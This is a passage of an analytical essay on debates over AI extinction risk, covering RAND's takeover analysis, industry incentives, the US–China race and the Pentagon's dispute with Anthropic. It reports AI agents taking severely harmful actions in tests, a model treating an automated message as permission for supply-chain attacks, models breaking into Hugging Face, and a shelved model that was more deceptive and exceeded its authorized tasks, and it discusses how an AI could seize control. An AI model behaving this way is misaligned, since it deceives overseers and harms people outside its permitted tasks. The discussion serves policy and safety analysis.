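In many of these cases, the agents' written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. If the agents believed that, the incidents would show poor judgment more than a willingness to hurt people. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and found that the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence became unambiguous. AISI is still unsure what its agents understood.

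Newer models have not improved consistently across companies. In Anthropic's re-creation of an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks in simulation more often than two of its predecessors. The model often asked for permission first, then treated an automated message as approval. Souly and colleagues think the model's awareness that it was in a simulation may explain some of this behavior, but they remain concerned.

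All of this falls well short of taking over the world. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel of experts, concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The panel published its review in February, before AISI's incident and before most of the others came to light. Even so, Axios lists long-term planning and resisting shutdown among the abilities that are still inadequate, and no agent in these cases came close to demonstrating them at the scale a takeover would require.

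### If an AI were already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects that RAND studied the wrong problem. It argues that people usually seize power by showing enough force to make further resistance seem pointless, rather than by killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, by the nonprofit's count, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then kill the remaining people by any means and over any length of time.

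This objection weakens the calculation about survivors. Isolated islands are much less of an obstacle to a ruler with robots and centuries to act than to an attacker who has to finish before the power fails or the survivors recover. An AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but only until machines could do the work.

The objection also assumes the hardest part, that an AI would have means of coercion comparable to Germany's. Germany had an army in the Netherlands and had already fought there for several days. An AI would still have to meet RAND's second and third requirements. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a superintelligence would face many physical limits before it could go rogue, and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger. These are reasons to think an AI would fail to take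 control, but they offer little help if it succeeded.

Gaining control also doesn't guarantee keeping it forever. The Netherlands was free again five years after the bombing of Rotterdam, largely because of outside armies, and rulers who seemed secure have often fallen to rivals or revolts. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, though competing AI systems might play that part. Unlimited time would make extinction easier to carry out, but the AI would still need a motive.

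The Observatory also complains that RAND studied only three methods, when something much more intelligent than the researchers might think of a fourth. People who make this argument often compare it to chess, where a beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. A skeptic can answer that intelligence helps only if an AI has enough resources, just as a grandmaster with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone. The skeptic can also object that no study could refute a danger that nobody has described. That is true, but RAND chose a hypothesis about every possible scenario, so the scenarios it left out weaken its conclusion.

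One missing scenario is extinction as a side effect. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, so an objective of extinction comes first on its list. But sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo without anyone planning to. An AI that ran a vast industrial economy for some other purpose could similarly destroy the conditions people need to live. It would first need more power than any system has today, so this scenario also depends on people losing control.

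### Whether to stop

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI. Since they care a great deal, he argues, they should not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

The RAND study doesn't support this conclusion by itself. It did not estimate the probability of extinction, the value of the benefits or how much a shutdown would reduce the danger, and the answer depends on all three. It is also possible to value the benefits highly and still favor a delay. Suppose governments hold back the most advanced AI for five years, and it would otherwise have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. The delay then costs 30 million lives. Counting only people alive today, it saves just as many if it lowers the chance of extinction by

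30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

A delay would have to remove almost all of the risk to be worthwhile if the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, but only an eighth of it if the risk is 3%, the specialists' median. This calculation leaves out future generations, the other benefits of AI and the cost of enforcing a delay. But it shows that a delay can be worthwhile even when AI would save tens of millions of lives, so Vermeer's argument is not enough to decide whether to delay.

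His argument also addresses only one kind of shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls the likelihood of extinction on the present course unacceptably high. It recommends, among other things, that the United States build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. A government could build that capability while companies continued their work, and use it only if the danger became clearer.

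RAND's four requirements suggest a better argument for continuing AI development. Robots that could run power stations and chip factories without people would be hard to overlook, so governments could wait for signs of them before stopping development, and keep most of its benefits in the meantime. But this would work only if governments noticed the signs in time and were able to stop development, so even this argument is a reason to prepare for a halt. Anthropic did not know about the January break-in for months, which suggests that people can miss early signs even in systems they own.

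Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting dangerous gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, which would all help whether or not the attacker is an AI. He also supports research on AI safety. The first three measures would make his scenarios harder to carry out, but they would do less against methods RAND did not study. Safety research matters more for those methods.

### Extinction and catastrophe

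As Axios notes, some estimates of the chance of "doom" include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control that people survive, as well as extinction. Anthropic's chief executive gives a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is not directly comparable with a forecaster's estimate of the chance that every human will die.

RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons depends entirely on this distinction. A war that killed 7 billion people would not count as extinction. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is manageable has misunderstood it.

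Other RAND work has paid more attention to disasters that people survive. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) introduces a study of six threats, including AI, that could set back civilization. Only some of them raise the possibility of extinction. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux worries about a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears away institutions and people's control over their lives. Jeff Alstott is more concerned that AI could give attackers the knowledge they need to make biological weapons. Nidhi Kalra worries more about climate change and nuclear war than about AI.

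Vermeer himself has worked on a catastrophe short of extinction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to work out what was happening and recommend a response. Two reports recommend measures that a government could adopt without taking a view on extinction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers and governments to build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure from the start. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers.

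Most AI safety policy should therefore be based on the risk of catastrophe. Preventing the death of a tenth of humanity would be reason enough to protect nuclear command systems, control access to dangerous biological capabilities and prepare to isolate or shut down rogue agents. These measures would also reduce the risk of extinction, since an AI would probably have to get past the same defenses to kill everyone.

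Some people think this gets the priorities backwards. A respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future argues that preventing extinction should come before everything else, and that extinction could happen quickly or through a gradual loss of human power. The argument has some merit because survivors of a catastrophe can work out what went wrong and build better defenses, whereas extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake and prevents every future generation from existing.

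The difference matters most for measures that would require great sacrifices even if they worked, such as a worldwide ban lasting decades. The risk of a severe but recoverable disaster might not justify such a ban, while a substantial risk of extinction could. A permanent loss of control should be weighed like extinction even if everyone survives, because people could not later reverse the decision that led to it.

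## The argument that industry profits from alarm

Many of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone work for companies that build it, which Lindsay finds suspicious. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, he argues that AI companies, defense contractors and the officials who buy weapons all gain when other people believe superintelligence is coming, whether they hope for it or dread it.

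### The precedent of cyberwar

The academic term for what worries Lindsay is securitization, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat to make exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, introduced it in the 1990s to explain how governments come to treat subjects such as migration as emergencies. In Wæver's account, the threat may be real or imaginary, as long as the audience accepts that normal rules are too slow to deal with it. Lindsay uses the word more narrowly, to mean exaggeration by people with an incentive to exaggerate.

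His example is cyberwar, where he thinks people played up the threat of a catastrophic attack and gave too little attention to espionage, which is less dramatic but much more common. In 2012, for instance, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". No such attack has hit the United States since, but by 2015 hackers whom officials linked to China had stolen government records on about 22 million people. The example is a fair warning to a profession that has overreacted before, though it can't show that the profession is overreacting now.

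Lindsay also suspects that much talk of AGI is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. He criticizes Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, for predicting that AI will bring both order and chaos. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so he thinks contradictory stories like this can be used to promise anything. But order and chaos can coexist, as when railroads gave Europe punctual timetables and also helped its armies mobilize for war.

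His own theory is similarly loose. He writes that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse are both useful for selling AI, so a company's optimism and its pessimism would both confirm his suspicion. The theory can be tested only if someone specifies how alarm is supposed to benefit companies. It could attract customers and investors, bring in rules that shut out smaller rivals, or, when the alarm is about China, win government contracts and light regulation.

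### Customers and investors

AI companies need enormous sums before they know whether the spending will pay off. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centers by 2029. Investors accept such spending more readily if they think AGI will solve every other scientific problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, calls the promise of AGI central to the industry's pitch to investors. It also cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

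Aschenbrenner is the clearest individual case. According to Transformer, the hedge fund he started shortly after publishing his forecast now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. If enough people believe the forecast, those investments gain value even before anyone knows whether it is right.

This is good evidence that the promise of AGI attracts money. It is harder to show that warnings of extinction do. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that they can, because they advertise the technology's extraordinary power. That may work on a general or an investor who wants the most powerful system available. But the warnings also frighten legislators, and few companies would choose advertising that might get their product banned. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes the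 political reaction to that summer's warnings and break-ins, which included a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development.

### Rules that keep out rivals

Safety rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million spends all of it. That is why Lindsay distrusts big AI firms that ask for such rules. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly calls talk of AI ending humanity a distraction that helps companies get favorable regulations.

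The best evidence for this argument is from May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. An established company might like such a rule, although Altman also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies.

Companies' later actions fit the charge poorly. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly all start-ups. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against it. In August 2025 the same firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda".

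A company might still praise regulation in general while opposing each bill. That would be hypocritical, but it would not keep out competitors. Companies also disagree about which rules they want. Anthropic has asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits "misguided". Even if "the industry" has an interest in regulation, that doesn't show which rules a given company wants.

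### China as a sales pitch

The evidence that companies profit from fear of China is much stronger. Transformer traces the practice to 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The judgment of someone who heard the pitch is valuable because most evidence about motives is indirect.

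Companies that sell to the military used a similar argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

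These companies might have won the same contracts without mentioning China. China is a serious military competitor, and Transformer accepts that some who warn about it are sincere. Invoking China looks more opportunistic when a company's request has little to do with defense. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

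The pattern is older than these companies. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japanese dominance in AI. The AI Now Institute describes the program as a failure even by its own standards. Japan's advanced computing effort also fell short, so Japan turned out to be less of a threat than Washington had thought.

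### What a self-interested announcement is worth

None of this shows that AGI is far away. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. The profit motive affects how much weight the company's word should carry as evidence, and Bayes' rule makes this precise.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will build AGI within a few years, and the company then announces that it will. If it would have made the announcement whether or not it was true, the official has learned nothing and should stay at 20%. If it would make the announcement with probability 0.9 when true and 0.6 when false, the estimate rises slightly:

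(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

| Chance of the announcement if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Estimate after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% |

The announcement is evidence against imminent AGI only in the bottom row, where the company is more likely to make it when it is false. A company close to AGI might keep quiet for security reasons, while one running out of money might boast. But a skeptic who relies on that row needs evidence that a particular company behaves this way, not just that it profits from the announcement.

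With the middle row's figures, silence would cut the estimate to about 6%, which makes it more informative than the announcement. Three independent announcements would raise the estimate to 46%, but companies competing for the same investors feel pressure to match one another's promises, so the second and third may add almost nothing.

An official can avoid much of this problem by relying on evidence that does not require trusting anyone, such as a mathematical proof, which a computer can check no matter who profits from it. METR's investigation of Anthropic requires more trust because the company controlled METR's access.

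### Who gives the warnings

The idea that machines could escape human control is much older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and that people would need to keep docile. OpenAI had no product when it launched as a nonprofit in 2015, but it wrote in its founding statement that it was "equally hard to imagine" how much damage human-level AI might do. The AI Now Institute quotes that line as an example of how hope and fear both promote an image of all-powerful AI. OpenAI still needed donors and recruits, but Turing and Good had no such organization to promote. Their warnings show that marketers did not invent the concern, though they are not evidence that the danger will arrive soon.

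Some people have quit their jobs to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post that Biddle quotes. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, agreed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

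In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls such scenarios absurd but welcomes Coxon's post because it shows what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. A skeptic can take the same position. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, so Frankfurt's term describes him poorly. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people who work together can convince one another of something false.

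The theory fits Yudkowsky even less well. He wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from his warnings. His own financial interests, a book to sell and an institute that needs donations, are small compared with trillions of dollars of data centers.

Skepticism can be profitable too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". As Transformer points out, the argument for denying China advanced chips weakens if AGI is not the goal. Without those restrictions, Nvidia would have more customers. Krishnan may well believe what he said, but his statement should be treated with the same caution as an AI laboratory's announcement.

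Research institutions also depend on funders with opinions about AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded RAND, whose researchers nevertheless concluded that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. Scholars also have reputations to protect. Lindsay has spent years arguing that war depends on human judgment, a position that AGI would challenge.

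### Whether superintelligence hides ordinary dangers

Sincere warnings could still do harm by drawing attention away from more likely problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), industry critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in The Guardian that policymakers worry about hypothetical superintelligence and overlook the danger of using unreliable AI where mistakes can do serious harm.

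Lindsay thinks the hype hides the dangers of miscalculation and long wars, as well as the danger that governments will buy AI when they should be investing in people. He also fears a financial crash. In late 2025 he thought the AI boom was probably in its mania phase, and that a sudden retreat could do more harm to global security than an intelligence explosion, especially if the retreat coincided with a crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine.

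A crash and an intelligence explosion are partly alternatives. Investors may never recover what they spent on data centers if AI stops improving. If it improves as fast as the November forecasts suggest, they may do very well, and loss of control becomes the more urgent problem. An official who is unsure which will happen has reason to prepare for both. In a crash, hype would have helped create the danger as well as hide it, because investors who believed exaggerated promises would have inflated the bubble.

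### The false report about a Chinese ship

Biddle's article in The Intercept uses one incident to argue that people are worrying about the wrong doomsday. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on September 18 in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, the American military had received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

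*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like ordinary work. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look and called off the operation.

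The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. If the report had described its sources as ICD 203 requires, a reader might have seen that a chatbot had identified the cargo and checked it sooner. CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output.

The incident was serious, but the account became more dramatic with each retelling. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, could not establish what the ship was carrying and got no comment from the Pentagon. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that an operation "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict". One source said the report "almost started a war". The Intercept's headline states this as fact, and Biddle adds that the incident could have led to human extinction.

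That would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone, which RAND considered implausible. Biddle complains that people who fear rogue AI are vague about how it would end humanity, but he skips the same steps. There was also a precedent without AI in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, inspectors found nothing, and the incident caused a bitter diplomatic dispute. Armed boarding in wartime is more dangerous, but it does not automatically lead to war.

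The incident supports Lindsay's view that ordinary AI used carelessly can cause a crisis, since no system had slipped out of control or pursued a goal of its own. But the incident does not show that fear of superintelligence caused the carelessness. Fear of falling behind is a likelier influence. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up military AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and officials told CNN that the country must not lag behind a future enemy such as China. Skeptics who want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster share some of this problem, although Horowitz and Kahn also want it to train people not to trust the systems too much.

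The danger also received attention. Ruberry (2026) reported it in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* two days after CNN did, and described analysts' fears of catastrophic miscalculation. In October, Slovic and Lin (2026) warned in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The subject had already come up at the United Nations, in Congress and at US–China summits, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

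Experiments have also failed to find that warnings about AI's existential risks distract the public from its present harms. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed such warnings to some of more than 10,000 participants. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Distraction could still be a problem in government, because officials have less time than survey respondents and have to choose what to fund. Nobody who claims that distraction occurs has identified a program that lost money or staff to superintelligence work.

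Loss of control over an AI can also cause the kind of miscalculation that skeptics want officials to worry about. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that a Chinese model's break-in "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". A government attacked by a runaway AI might blame a rival state and retaliate.

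## The charge that safety advocacy helps China

Competition hawks worry less about what AI might do than about which country will have the best AI. They argue that people who call for safety rules or pauses are helping China catch up, whatever their motives. The idea of a race has shaped American policy since January 2025, when President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to report safety information to the government. By December 2026, however, a leading company had held back a model over safety, and a US security agency had reportedly asked companies to stop a line of research.

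### The argument and who makes it

Few people lay out the hawks' case in full, but officials and senators have supplied each part of it:

1. A lead in AI is worth a great deal, both militarily and economically.
2. Safety rules and pauses cost time.
3. China will not slow down if the United States does.
4. People who campaign for such rules therefore weaken American security.

Vice President JD Vance made the first point at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, he emphasized keeping American AI "the gold standard worldwide". He also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The White House published an action plan that July, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the government as treating AI like a contest with one finish line and one winner. Some Democrats agree about the stakes. Chuck Schumer,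 their Senate leader, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "everywhere".

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes lobbyists who used the same reasoning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected that ban 99 to 1 in July 2025.

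Vance was less certain about the third point than hawks usually are. In May 2025, a New York Times interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The Pentagon came closest to stating the conclusion in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces in his AI strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

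Officials can also cite the race with China to justify policies that other hawks oppose. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which were much more powerful than the chips that earlier rules had allowed. Many hawks objected to that sale, so it does not refute their argument. But a government that lets China buy some of the hardware it most needs is in a weak position to complain that safety tests help China.

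### What a lead is worth

Arbel and Tokson see no clear end to an AI race, unlike the space race, which ended when American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. They think a country could win for good only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. If officials have this in mind, Arbel and Tokson argue, they should say so and let the public debate it.

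The commercial reward for leading in AI may also be smaller than it looks. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the biggest one from competitors. Arbel and Tokson find little of this effect in AI, where customers can switch models to save money and companies change places on the leaderboards from month to month.

The main exception is AI that improves itself, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May that this would give anyone a lasting advantage. They expected diminishing returns and thought chips, factories and electricity would limit progress. METR's November estimate that AI was responsible for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic makes their view harder to defend, though it doesn't show that the gains will keep compounding.

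### What safety costs in time

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

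The hawks are therefore right that safety work causes delays. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new model. Published estimates of the American lead range from two to eight months, so a two-month delay equals between a quarter of the lead and all of it.

Delaying a model's release for testing need not slow research, because a company can work on its next model while it tests the last one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and then tests each for two. If it starts the next model immediately, every release is two months late, but the delay never grows. If it waits for the tests to finish, each cycle takes six months instead of four. After two years it has released four models instead of the six it would have released without testing, which puts it eight months behind. Hawks therefore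 have much more reason to worry about rules that stop work during testing than about rules that only postpone a release.

Some of the delay may also have been needed to finish the product. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would be a liability to an army or a bank, even if it scored well on benchmarks.

One case can't show how much safety measures slow AI development in general. OpenAI set its own standards and decided when a model met them, whereas a government licensing office might take far longer. An indefinite moratorium, which Yudkowsky wants, would cause a longer delay than any test. Hawks often call all of these "safety", though the White House's own action plan called for research on controlling AI and tests of the national security risks of advanced models.

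### Whether China would slow down

China already imposes some delays on its own companies. Since August 2023, it has required security assessments for many AI services before they reach the public. Much of this screening is political censorship, which does little to prevent a catastrophe, but it still takes time. Chinese officials have also taken up some of the concerns that American hawks dismiss. A safety framework from a Chinese standards committee in September 2024 listed the risk that AI might try to seize control from humans. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

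China's emphasis on adopting existing AI also does not suggest that its government is staking everything on AGI. But China has declined to endorse international documents on military AI, and none of this shows that it would match an American pause.

China might slow down anyway, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also use distillation, training one model on another's output. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

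The effect of a delay depends on how much Chinese companies rely on this copying. Suppose China is eight months behind and American companies delay their releases by two months. If Chinese companies make all their progress independently, the American lead falls to six months. If they can only copy what Americans release, the delay holds them up for two months too, and the lead stays at eight. The actual lead would probably be somewhere in between, since Chinese companies also have ideas of their own. Nobody can distill an unreleased model, so in this respect OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 may even have protected its lead.

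Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies leak slowly. The United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and China still struggles to match the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. Hawks who want a lasting lead would do better to protect chips than to oppose safety tests.

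China's behavior also depends partly on what it sees the United States do. If American officials describe AI as a race for dominance, Chinese officials have reason to treat American investment as a threat and speed up. American officials can then cite China's response as proof that they were right. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other. The United States could learn more about China's intentions by proposing specific limits, but Trump rejected global control of AI in a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

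### If AGI is near, and if it is far away

The hawks' argument doesn't fit well with skepticism about imminent AGI. If AGI is twenty years away, a two-month delay is less than 1% of the wait, and the lead may pass between the two countries several times before it matters, so it is hard to argue that a single round of safety tests would lose the contest. A permanent slowdown would be more serious, since rules that made American research 10% slower would set it back about two years over that period.

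If AGI is two years away, two months could matter a great deal. But its dangers are then also about two years away, so an official can't cite AGI as the reason to hurry while dismissing those dangers as science fiction. Arbel and Tokson call racing to build a superintelligent system "a race toward a brick wall", and think it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy one before anyone can reliably align it.

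Alexandr Wang, who urged Trump in 2025 to win the "AI War", seems to have felt this tension. Now Meta's chief AI officer, he recently warned leaders against a "handover" of society to AI. He wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without limits (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

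A hawk can accept that AGI is near and dangerous and still want to hurry. If the United States stops and China doesn't, the world still faces whatever dangers Chinese AGI brings, and Americans have less influence over it. The choice then depends on weighing the risk that people lose control of AGI against the risk that China builds it first. If a delay lowered the first risk by one percentage point and raised the second by ten, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than ten times as bad as China finishing first.

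Someone who thinks loss of control would probably kill everyone could accept that trade, while someone who expects it to resemble a bad cyberattack would not. If both countries slow down together, the risk of losing control falls and neither gains on the other. Even a hawk who opposes a unilateral pause therefore has a reason to find out whether China would agree to a joint one.

### Military AI that already exists

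The hawks' best answer is that the case for haste doesn't depend on AGI. Armed forces already use AI to find targets, analyze intelligence and break into computers. Arbel and Tokson note that Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can identify and destroy a target without explicit human permission. A country that adopts such weapons late could lose soldiers, or a war, even if nobody ever builds AGI. The short-lived cybersecurity advantages that Danzig describes don't depend on AGI either.

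This is a strong argument for buying and using military AI faster, and skeptics such as Horowitz and Kahn largely agree with it. But it is a weaker argument against safety rules for the most advanced models. The software that steers a drone through the last part of an attack can be small and specialized, and a rule for models that cost more than $100 million to train would not apply to it. The Pentagon's certification of models for classified work can also cause much longer delays than OpenAI's tests did.

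Still, advanced general-purpose models are increasingly useful for planning, intelligence and hacking, so delaying their release does affect the armed forces. This is the hawks' strongest argument. But commanders also need reliable systems, and a few weeks of testing could make a system more useful in war. A weapon with "imperfect alignment" might attack something its commander wanted to protect, and an unreliable intelligence tool nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026.

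The argument from existing military AI applies most directly when a company limits how armed forces may use its models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon would not accept these limits and, after months of failed negotiations, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two different laws. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the move had no precedent. Trump also banned Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

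Anthropic sued, and so far the courts have disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, and blocked the wider bans |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Received Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

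In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The majority in Washington rejected that claim and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

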